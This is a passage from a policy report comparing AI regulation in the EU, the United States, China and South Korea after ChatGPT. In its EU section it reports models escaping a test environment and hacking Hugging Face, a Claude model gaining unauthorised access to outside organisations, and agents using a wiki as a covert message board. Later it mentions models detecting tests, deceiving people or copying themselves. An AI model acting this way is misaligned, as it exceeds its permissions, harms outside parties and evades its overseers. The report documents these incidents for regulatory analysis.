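The duties for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Providers of models already on the market when the duties took effect generally have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

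Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models, order a company to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a provider for giving a misleading answer to a request for information or refusing access to a model, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). The Commission exercises these powers through its AI Office, which the Act made the sole enforcer of the rules on general-purpose AI.

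The EU gained these powers days after a serious test case. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack "from a corporate blog", according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026).

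The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after it gained its powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to more than 30 providers, and those whose models pose systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their safety duties. In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about another case, in which its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. The reporting duty has therefore produced at least one report, though the Commission would not say when it received the report.

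In October the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests about the summer's hacks because it judged the documents they had already volunteered insufficient, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since.

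On December 6, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies. Two days earlier, Bloomberg had reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which might open that month or in January. The Commission had not yet announced a fine or restricted a model under these rules.

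Any case will depend on the research exemption. Lawyers have questioned whether the Act covers the hacks, because both happened during testing. The Commission could reply that a company that lets a model escape has failed to assess its risks properly, and people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents might count as such a failure. If the lawyers are right, the EU's safety rules for the most powerful models do not cover testing, a stage at which those models have proved dangerous.

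The AI Office also has few staff for its tasks. In June 2026 it employed more than 140 people, of whom just over 40 worked in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The Next Web put the unit that evaluates the most advanced models at 36 people in July. Britain's AI Security Institute, which cannot impose fines, had about 250 employees in 2025. Five members of the Parliament from different parties warned the Commission in May that the office's resources did not seem to match its tasks. Several think tanks added in an open letter to EU leaders that autumn that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and that the EU should be able to verify those declarations.

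### The delay to the high-risk rules

The general-purpose rules came into force on schedule, but the EU postponed much of the Commission's original plan. The rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, make up most of the Act and were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, amid a wider debate about whether regulation was making Europe less competitive, the Commission proposed to simplify the Act. According to *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段* (高, 2026), under the resulting amendments the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will apply from December 2, 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2, 2028.

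Some of the Commission's 2021 plan is in force. The Act's bans on practices such as scoring people unfairly have applied since February 2025, and chatbots have had to tell users that they are not human since August 2026. But the plan's protections for people wrongly rejected by hiring programs will not apply until at least December 2027, while OpenAI and Anthropic already have to answer questions under rules that negotiators wrote in 2023.

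National governments, which will enforce most of the high-risk rules, are also behind schedule. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 had told the Commission which authority would serve as their contact point.

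## The United States after ChatGPT: federal reversal and state laws

Within a year of ChatGPT's release, the Senate had held a prominent hearing, fifteen companies had made safety promises to the White House, and President Biden had signed an executive order requiring some developers to report to the government. None of these steps relied on a new law, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office. State laws now set the binding rules for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

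### The federal response of 2023

The federal government had little AI policy ready when ChatGPT appeared. The White House had published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, was finishing a guide to managing AI risks. Both were voluntary. Congress was not close to passing anything like the EU's AI Act, which was already halfway through the legislative process.

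On May 16, 2023, a Senate subcommittee questioned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, along with an IBM executive and the AI critic Gary Marcus. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, opened with a recording in which a software clone of his voice, made from his speeches, read remarks written by ChatGPT. Altman asked for regulation, including safety standards, independent audits, and a new agency that could grant and revoke licences for the most capable models. The IBM executive preferred rules for particular uses of AI.

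The hearing led to no law. Blumenthal and the subcommittee's senior Republican, Josh Hawley, published an outline for a licensing system that September, but Congress never voted on it. Another bipartisan group of senators held nine closed forums on AI and published a roadmap in May 2024. Its most concrete proposal was at least $32 billion a year in non-military spending on AI, similar to South Korea's response to AlphaGo.

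Without waiting for Congress, the White House announced commitments from seven companies in July 2023, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. Eight more joined in September. The companies promised to let outside experts test their models before release, to protect the models' weights (the numbers that training produces, which a thief would need to copy a model) and to develop ways of marking AI-generated content. The commitments were not legally binding. The Federal Trade Commission could perhaps have treated a broken promise as deception of consumers, but nobody tested the idea.

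Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on October 30, 2023, went further. A president needs authority from a statute to impose duties on companies, so for its main demand on developers the order used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government collect information about industries important to national defence. Companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, how they protected the weights and the results of their safety tests. The threshold was ten times the one the EU later chose, and probably no model had reached it yet. In January 2024 the White House said it had used the act to compel such reports. That September the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but it did not finish the rule before Biden left office.

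The US AI Safety Institute, announced two days after the order, had an even weaker legal basis. The Commerce Department set it up inside NIST to test models and write guidance. Congress allowed it up to $10 million in 2024 but never passed a law establishing it or defining its mission. It could not compel anyone to cooperate, but OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to give it access to new models before release.

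### What Trump revoked and what survived

Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, without needing a vote or having to give reasons. The reporting duty had lasted less than fifteen months. By contrast, Congress would have to pass a new statute to repeal the double-hull requirement it enacted after the *Exxon Valdez* spill. The reporting duty is the only American rule for frontier models that met the two-year limit after ChatGPT, and it fails the fourth question because it no longer protects anyone.

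In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to defend American companies against burdensome foreign regulation. He could make these changes by announcement because no statute prevented them.

The centre's testing work has since grown. It added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI after Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos model in April 2026, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). The executive order on early access to models that Trump signed in June 2026 kept participation voluntary for companies.

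State legislators copied the 10²⁶ threshold from Biden's order, and it now appears in the laws of California, New York and Illinois.

### Attempts to override the states

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a tax and spending bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99–1 on July 1 to remove this moratorium. Marsha Blackburn, the Republican who moved the amendment, wanted to keep state laws that protect children and musicians, and the vote was not mainly a defence of frontier safety rules. Groups that could point to clear victims therefore helped to preserve the states' power to legislate on risks that did not yet have clear victims.

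House Republicans considered adding a moratorium to the annual defence bill that autumn but dropped the plan, according to DC Journal. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal money from states with "onerous" ones. The order could not cancel state laws itself, because only Congress, or an agency using powers Congress gave it, can do that. In March 2026 the White House therefore asked Congress for a light-touch national law that would override state ones.

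One bill that followed, the Great American AI Act, combined federal safety rules for frontier models with sweeping limits on state law. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety but thought those limits made it harmful on balance. By mid-2026, Congress had not overridden any state AI laws. Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, reported for the Associated Press that states were increasingly regulating AI, though with narrower bills than those their governors had vetoed earlier.

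### From SB 1047 to SB 53

The narrowing is easiest to follow in California. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, published an outline of a frontier AI bill in September 2023 and introduced the full version, SB 1047, in February 2024. It was the first bill in any state or in Congress to focus on extreme risks from frontier models, according to *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025). The Legislature passed it in August 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024, and signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, exactly a year later.

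The table compares the final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) with SB 53 as the Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) described it just before the last votes.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who had duties | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million; operators of large computing clusters | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with the main duties only for those with annual revenue above $500 million |
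| Harm to prevent | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks or a model's crimes | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
| Before training | A safety protocol, cybersecurity and the ability to shut the model down | No duty |
| Before release | Test the model; no release if it poses an unreasonable risk | Publish a report on the model's risks |
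| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None, but the developer must disclose any use of outside evaluators |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

Even for the smallest model that SB 1047 covered, a fine could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. But these fines would have applied only if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. SB 53's fines are much smaller, but a developer can incur one merely by failing to publish a required document or follow its own safety framework. SB 1047 would also have let the state's attorney general seek damages and court orders, and created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve updates to the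 bill's thresholds.

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it imposed strict standards on large systems even when they performed basic functions. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he did not argue that the risks were imaginary or that California should leave them to Washington.

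The objection about size cannot be the whole explanation, because it applies equally to SB 53. That bill uses the same computing threshold and puts its main duties only on companies with large revenues. The state's Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups raised this objection in a letter printed in the California Legislature's (2025) analysis of the bill, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with a powerful model. Newsom signed the bill anyway. He may have been consistent by his own reasoning, since a threshold that misses some dangerous models does less harm in a disclosure law than in one that can block a release. Still, he seems to have cared more about how demanding the duties were than about which companies had to meet them.

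After the veto, Newsom asked three academics to lead a working group on frontier AI. Its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), came out in June 2025. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach, which meant publishing safety practices, protecting whistleblowers, reporting incidents and having third parties carry out evaluations. Wiener rewrote SB 53, which had been a bill about whistleblowers and public computing, to carry out many of these recommendations.

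The working group also gave politicians new evidence. In his veto message, the governor had asked for empirical analysis, and Bommasani and colleagues listed what companies and researchers had disclosed since then. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test. Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people make weapons. Some models could detect when they were being tested. These were also capability demonstrations, but most appeared in technical documents that few voters read. They reached legislators through experts the governor had chosen, without a public shock.

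Last-minute amendments then reduced the bill's burden on companies. On September 5, 2025, according to the California Legislature, the Assembly removed independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. It also removed the attorney general's power to change which developers the law would cover.

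By then SB 53 mostly required large developers to do things they already did. Anthropic supported it for that reason, and argued that without a law, companies might cut back their safety work to compete. The official list of opponents named eight business and trade associations but no AI developer. The Senate gave final approval by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The Legislature had also passed the stronger bill, so the narrower requirements mattered mainly because they won over the governor.

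The law still creates a new requirement for large developers, who must regularly send the state a confidential summary of any catastrophic risks they find in models used only inside the company. Torchio and Goodger had found no measures for such models in the EU's Code of Practice. But the September amendments also limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, so a developer may not have to report a model that escapes its control without injuring anyone.

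*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a November Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, describes the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose those practices, and then checks. Much depends on choices that officials are still making, such as how detailed the companies' frameworks must be and how to sort incident reports. The report also recommends that California strengthen outside evaluation and make sure it learns enough about serious incidents. The Assembly removed the audits from SB 53, which left the law relying much more on trust than on verification.

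### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California enacted its law. That version would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and she signed the amendments in March 2026. They brought the act closer to California's law, reduced the penalties and delayed enforcement until January 1, 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*. They also removed the ban on risky releases but kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026) reported that the amendments also created an office in the state's financial regulator to handle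 developers' filings.

Illinois reversed the trend towards weaker bills. Its House approved the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act unanimously in May 2026 (Varona, 2026, *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate*), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6. The act mostly follows California's, with the same computing and revenue thresholds, but it adds the annual independent audit that California had twice failed to enact. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), each large developer must hire an auditor with expertise in frontier model safety from January 1, 2028. The auditor's report describes any departure from the law, and the developer has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send it to the state. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

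An Illinois audit will check whether a developer complied with the law, which includes following the safety framework it wrote for itself. The act sets no maximum level of risk for a model, and a developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. The audits should catch developers that violate their frameworks, but a developer whose framework requires little could still pass.

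Together, the three laws reach most of the industry. Illinois lawmakers estimated that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026) of Capitol News Illinois. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the states have in effect set a national standard, since developers sell the same models everywhere. The approach also has support on the political right. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favours free markets, calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules could.

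CSIS found, however, that the EU's rules cover more models, risks and kinds of harm than any of the state laws. Among the American bills it compared, the most demanding failed and those that matched industry practice passed. None of the later bills revived SB 1047's shutdown requirement.

### Was the window too small?

Two months after the SB 1047 veto, Leicht (2024), a policy specialist at the think tank KIRA, argued in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that ChatGPT's release had opened a policy window "too small for the ambitions thrown at it". He thought safety advocates had tried to regulate abilities that models did not yet have, with rules whose burdens come at once but whose benefits are invisible until much later. He added that dire predictions that don't come true make the next warning harder to believe. He also expected the opposition that had organised during the fight over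 SB 1047 to be more effective the next time. In his view, advocates should have used the window to build and protect expert bodies such as the AI Safety Institute, whose advice would carry weight when the risks became more concrete.

Leicht was right about Biden's order, which he had described as in peril seven weeks before Trump revoked it. The institute's history also partly supports him. It outlived the order and kept its testing agreements, but it lost its name and part of its mission because nobody had persuaded Congress to write them into law. Leicht had wanted advocates to make the institutes' position more secure, but this case suggests that doing so would have required the kind of legislation he thought was too ambitious for the window.

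Leicht was too pessimistic about the states. California passed a frontier law, SB 53, less than ten months after he wrote, over the objections of several of the same trade groups, and New York and Illinois followed. The failed bill, SB 1047, also helped the later ones through what Kingdon called "softening up," in which advocates float a proposal, lose, and revise it while people get used to the idea. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 led to a working group, whose report became the basis for SB 53. That law then became the model for the other two states. If advocates had kept quiet in 2024, as Leicht's argument implies they should have, Newsom probably would not have commissioned the report.

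Leicht's standard was higher, however. He doubted that the early campaigns had made governments much more likely to pass comprehensive laws able to reduce the largest risks by about 2028. The state laws are not comprehensive, and none of them lets officials stop a dangerous release. He was largely right about the size of the window, since the parts of SB 1047 that would have restricted developers most have not come back. The main exception is Illinois's audit requirement, which passed in 2026, after models had shown more of the abilities that Leicht thought were still too hypothetical to regulate.

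### How much credit ChatGPT deserves

Newsom signed SB 53 two years and ten months after ChatGPT's release, which is outside the two-year limit, and the New York and Illinois laws came even later. The California Legislature passed SB 1047 within 21 months of the release, so the answer to the third question would have been yes if Newsom had signed it.

The texts of the order and the bills are evidence that ChatGPT deserves some credit. SB 1047 took its 10²⁶ threshold and its definition of a large computing cluster, including the networking speed, from Biden's order, and SB 53 kept the threshold. Biden's order and Wiener's first outline were clearly products of the alarm of 2023. American legislators had no frontier safety bill pending in November 2022, so ChatGPT and the models that soon followed it did more to create the proposals in the United States than in Europe.

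That is a weaker claim than saying that ChatGPT caused the laws. By 2025, legislators had more recent reasons to act: the veto, the working group's evidence about newer models, the end of the federal reporting duty and the defeat of the moratorium. In July 2025, Phillips-Robins and Singer noted that state legislators believed they had a chance to shape AI policy for the whole country, which Congress's failure to act had given them. The connection to ChatGPT is even weaker in Illinois. Its legislators were already considering audits in 2025, when Bommasani and colleagues mentioned their bills, but the final House vote came about seven weeks after Mythos had changed the debate in Washington.

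## China and South Korea after ChatGPT, 2023 to 2026

China's rules for chatbots like ChatGPT took effect on August 15, 2023, eight and a half months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. South Korea's AI Basic Act, a general law on AI, took effect on January 22, 2026, more than three years after the release. Both governments were already working on AI rules when ChatGPT came out. China had just finished its Deep Synthesis Provisions, and South Korean legislators had been introducing AI bills for years.

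OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, but people there soon found ways to use it. Sun and Zeng report in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* that logins were on sale on the shopping site Taobao shortly after the release. By February 2023 the authorities had told Tencent and Ant Group, two large technology companies, to keep ChatGPT off their platforms. On April 11 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published draft measures on generative AI.

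### From the April draft to the August rules

The draft required generated content to be "true and accurate", and it required providers to be able to ensure the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of their training data. No developer could meet these requirements, because language models sometimes invent facts and developers train them on text from millions of websites. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, called the accuracy requirement a potentially insurmountable hurdle.

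The consultation closed on May 10, and the administration and six other agencies issued the final text in July. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* (2023) called this unusually quick. The table compares the draft, as translated in DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), with the final text in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

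| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final measures, August 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use of generative AI products, and services to the public | Services to the public only |
| Accuracy of output | Content must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to make content more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve it in these respects |
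| Security assessment and algorithm filing | All public services | Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people |
| Prohibited output | Prevent a repeat within three months, for example by retraining the model | Stop it, remove it, correct the model and tell the authorities; no deadline |
| Users' identities | Users must give their real identities | No such duty |
| Users' data | No profiling of users from what they type | No ban on profiling, but no collection of unnecessary personal information |
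| Overreliance and addiction | Protect all users | Protect minors |
| Penalties where no other law provides one | Warnings, then suspension or termination of the service and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Warnings, then suspension |

The most important change was that the final measures require a provider to make enough effort to improve its chatbot's accuracy, whereas under the draft it would have broken the rules whenever the chatbot produced a false statement.

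Some of the other changes matter less than they seem to. Providers still have to check users' identities because the Deep Synthesis Provisions require it. Any chatbot with a large audience can influence public opinion, so the main products still need a security assessment. Sun and Zeng report that eleven companies had completed their filings and received approval by September 4, 2023. They see the assessment as offsetting the lighter penalties, but the draft would have required one from every provider, so narrowing the requirement was also a concession. The final measures contain no fines but refer to laws that do, such as the Personal Information Protection Law, which allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of a company's annual turnover.

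A few duties expanded. Providers must now report to the authorities both illegal content and users who break the law. The Cyberspace Administration can also have other agencies block foreign services that don't comply.

Baidu, Xiaomi, SenseTime and other companies commented on the draft, as did research institutes with ties to the industry ministry, and Sun and Zeng think this feedback explains several of the changes. The six agencies that signed the final text with the Cyberspace Administration included the science ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission, the main economic planning agency. Both are responsible for promoting AI, and the final text added articles encouraging innovation, domestic chips and shared training data. Chinese companies and ministries realised within weeks how the rules would hurt them, because the draft threatened an industry that the government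 wanted to catch up with OpenAI.

### Why China could act so quickly

The Cyberspace Administration can issue binding rules under existing statutes without a vote in the legislature. It could also reuse two sets of rules it had just finished. One was the Deep Synthesis Provisions. The other, in force since March 2022, covered recommendation algorithms, the software that decides what people see in a news or shopping app.

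Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, traces the algorithm rules to the Communist Party's worry that Toutiao, a news app that selects stories automatically, was weakening its control over what people read. In 2020 a widely shared magazine article described how delivery companies' algorithms were exploiting and endangering riders. The public was furious, and within a year the draft rules included protections for workers whose schedules are set by an algorithm. Because the article described identifiable victims, it was closer to a focusing event in Birkland's sense than ChatGPT was. It added protections to rules that were already being developed for other reasons.

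The algorithm rules also created a registry. Developers of algorithms that could influence public opinion must file information about how they train and use them, including the datasets, and assess their own security. The generative AI measures therefore didn't need a new disclosure system. They refer providers to the registry in one article and to the Deep Synthesis Provisions for labeling rules in another. Sheehan calls reusable tools of this kind "regulatory scaffolding". But when officials first met companies to discuss filings, the officials reportedly understood so little of the technical detail that the companies had to explain it with metaphors.

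The Deep Synthesis Provisions already covered chatbots, but the Cyberspace Administration judged them insufficient. According to Sheehan, it had designed them for deepfakes, and labeling does little about the problems of text from a language model. The provisions also applied only to services supplied over the internet. Sheehan says that ChatGPT's performance, and the public interest that followed, prompted the new measures. ChatGPT thus led to a binding rule in China well within two years, although it had no obvious victims there either.

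### Content control and safety

Whether that rule protects safety depends on what counts as safety. Sheehan describes information control as a central goal of China's rules on algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI. The first requirement in the generative AI measures is to uphold "Core Socialist Values", and the next few lines ban content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. Companies won concessions on accuracy, data and fines, but very few on information control.

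Other duties would be useful under any government. Providers must try to prevent discrimination, protect personal data, keep minors from becoming addicted to the service, and act against users who use it for crime. These duties are binding and count as safety in a broad sense.

The measures do much less about severe accidents and misuse. A service needs a security assessment if it could sway public opinion, regardless of its other capabilities, so a model that could help a few customers break into a power station might not need one. Developers also have no duties under the measures until they offer a model to the public. The EU's AI Act has a similar exemption for research.

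In February 2024 a Chinese national standards committee published basic security requirements for generative AI services, which listed 31 risks. Eight were violations of socialist values, nine were kinds of discrimination, and most of the rest concerned commercial wrongdoing and violations of other people's rights. Developers had to check a random sample of at least 4,000 items of training data and find at least 96% of them acceptable. They also had to put test questions to the model, and at least 90% of a sample of its answers had to pass. The committee advised developers to watch for models that might deceive people or copy themselves, and for misuse in making malware or biological and chemical weapons, but it set no test for any of these. A national standard based on the same approach took effect in November 2025.

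Filing had become routine by then, and 346 services had filed by March 2025. A separate AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2024 and revised a year later, discusses loss of control over AI and AI help with weapons at more length, but companies don't have to follow it.

Since September 1, 2025, China's binding labelling rules have required providers to put a visible or audible label on AI-generated content that might mislead people, and a hidden one in the file's metadata. The Deep Synthesis Provisions already required something similar of providers. The new rules mainly add duties for social media platforms, which must look for the hidden labels and warn viewers when they find one or suspect that content is synthetic. Users must declare synthetic content they post. California's AB 730, by contrast, does not apply to platforms.

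The labelling rules are administrative rules like the others, although IAPP's *China releases AI Plus plan, rolls out AI labeling law* calls them a law. Days before they took effect, the State Council published a much larger plan, AI Plus, to spread AI through the economy. According to Mayer Brown's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), one goal is for more than 70% of the relevant market to use AI agents and a new generation of smart devices by 2027. The government has kept adding rules about content while trying to greatly increase AI use.

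### The general AI law that has not come

Sheehan and many Chinese scholars expected the separate rules to lead to a single national AI law. Morrison Foerster's *China* (2023) reported that the State Council's legislative plan for 2023 included preparing a draft, and Akin's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024) reported that the draft was in the 2024 plan too. In April 2024, a group of universities and legal institutes published a model law under which companies would need a licence for activities on a "negative list" and would only have to register the rest. But the government did not publish a draft, and Trivium China's *Still no timeline for an AI Law* (2025) noted in May 2025 that the law had not become a higher priority.

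Official language became more urgent in 2026, though not consistently:

- In March the chairman of the legislature's standing committee promised more research on AI legislation, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions* (2026), while naming several other laws that he planned to pass that year.
- In May the State Council promised faster work on comprehensive AI legislation in the preface to its annual plan. China IP Law Update's *China State Council's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026) translates the whole document, and no AI law appears among the 14 drafts due for submission or the 28 others in preparation.
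- In July the planning agency said it would speed up the AI Law, as IT Home, a Chinese technology site, reported.
- In September the minister of state security called for a system to prevent and control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026).
- On November 3 an official of the planning agency promised again to accelerate "basic and comprehensive" legislation. Caixin, a Chinese business news outlet, pointed out in its report that the country still had no national law devoted to AI.

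Three days later the standing committee adopted laws on cross-border corruption and Antarctica, among others. The only AI item in Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) is the ratification of an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization.

China's legislature has addressed the subject once, in October 2025, when it added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. The article commits the state to supporting AI research, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk assessment and safety supervision. It gives regulators a firmer basis for future rules but imposes no specific duty on developers.

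Some Chinese lawyers defend the delay. In China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and Dai Xin of Peking University argue for specific rules first and a comprehensive law once conditions are right. They think the uses of AI differ too much for one law to handle them precisely. They also want legislators to focus for now on removing barriers to AI development, and to turn the registry and the security assessments into higher-level law when appropriate. Their argument is reasonable, and the EU's trouble with its rules for high-risk uses gives it some support. The argument also suits agencies that can already issue rules without a new statute. The 2017 national plan aimed for the first AI laws and regulations by 2025, and China met that goal with regulations.

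### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's privacy regulator was the first in the country to respond to ChatGPT, as Italy's had been, and new rules took much longer. In July 2023 the regulator fined OpenAI 3.6 million won (about $2,800) for failing to promptly report that the March 20 fault had exposed the data of 687 users in the country.

South Korean legislators began introducing a new set of AI bills in July 2020, soon after the earlier ones lapsed. Most were meant to promote the industry, but one from July 2021 proposed extra duties for uses of AI that could endanger people's lives or spread unfair discrimination. On February 14, 2023, eleven weeks after ChatGPT's release, a National Assembly subcommittee merged seven bills, nearly all of which predated ChatGPT, into one.

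ChatGPT may have sped up this merger, but the merged bill lapsed when the Assembly's term ended in May 2024. It contained the principle that companies could launch AI products before the government regulated them, and civil society groups and the National Human Rights Commission objected.

That same month, South Korea hosted a summit on AI safety in Seoul, where governments agreed to build a network of safety institutes. South Korea opened its own AI Safety Institute on November 27, 2024, inside a state electronics research centre. The institute studies risks and tests models, but it cannot compel companies to cooperate.

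Members of the new Assembly introduced AI bills at once, and a committee merged 19 of them into the AI Basic Act, which no longer included the principle of launching first and regulating later. The Assembly passed the Act on December 26, 2024, by 260 votes to 1, with 3 abstentions. Relations between the parties were strained, as the Assembly had impeached President Yoon Suk Yeol twelve days earlier over his declaration of martial law. But they had agreed on the bill beforehand, as MLex's *South Korea's landmark AI law to go into full force as planned* (2026) notes.

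The vote came two years and 26 days after ChatGPT's release, just outside the two-year limit. But three months earlier, the Assembly had toughened the law on sexual deepfakes within weeks of a scandal.

The act combines industrial policy with safety law. As passed, it had 43 articles. Fourteen support research and industry, for example with training data, data centres and help for small firms, and ten concern ethics and trust. Another article gives the AI Safety Institute a legal basis, which the US institute never had.

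Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* divides the Act's regulatory part into three tracks, and a system can fall under more than one.

**High-impact AI** means systems that could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in listed fields, such as health care, energy, transport, hiring and loans. A business must work out whether its system qualifies. If it does, the business must manage the risks, be able to explain results as far as technically possible, protect users, have people supervise the system and keep records. It should also try to assess the effect on basic rights beforehand, though the act doesn't strictly require this.

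Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* distinguishes the law's article on very large models from its provisions on high-impact uses. Under that article, developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry. The ministry's decree applies these requirements to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, the same number as in Biden's revoked order, that also meet further conditions. When the act took effect, officials said no model anywhere yet met all the conditions.

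Transparency rules require businesses to tell users that a product uses generative AI, to label what the AI produces, and to put a clear notice on realistic fakes.

The act also applies to foreign companies that serve South Korean users (Cooley, *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, 2026), and larger ones must appoint a representative in the country.

*South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that officials called the duties for the most powerful models a world first. The claim holds only among countries, because the EU's duties had applied since August 2025 and California's SB 53 had taken effect three weeks before the Korean act. South Korea has a better claim to be first on high-impact uses, since its duties for hiring software are already in force, while the EU has postponed its own.

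### Fines and the grace period

The largest fine under the act is 30 million won, about $20,000, far less than a large developer can face in California or the EU. Korean fines apply only to failing to tell users about the AI, failing to appoint a representative, or disobeying an order from the ministry. A developer that ignored the duties for very large models would therefore risk a fine only if it then refused an order to comply.

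Even these fines are on hold. *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law* (Yoo, 2026) reported a grace period of at least one year for both investigations and fines, so companies need not expect a fine before January 22, 2027. But AlgeriaTech, a technology news site, says the ministry can still investigate companies and suspend a dangerous service during that period. The two accounts are probably compatible, because the ministry reserved the right to investigate in exceptional cases, such as a death or a serious violation of human rights.

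Companies had asked the ministry to suspend the duties themselves, which it refused to do in December 2025, according to Yoo (2025), in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*. But for a company inclined to ignore a duty, one that nobody investigates or punishes differs little from a suspended one. IAPP's *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar, no bite* quotes official documents in which the ministry said it aimed for an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". The same article criticises the government for narrowing the act's reach by decree and for renaming the National AI Committee the National AI Strategy Committee, which it describes as a shift from oversight to growth.

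The Assembly also amended the act on December 30, 2025, before it had taken effect, mostly to promote AI. The amendments wrote the committee's new name into the law and encouraged public bodies to buy AI products.

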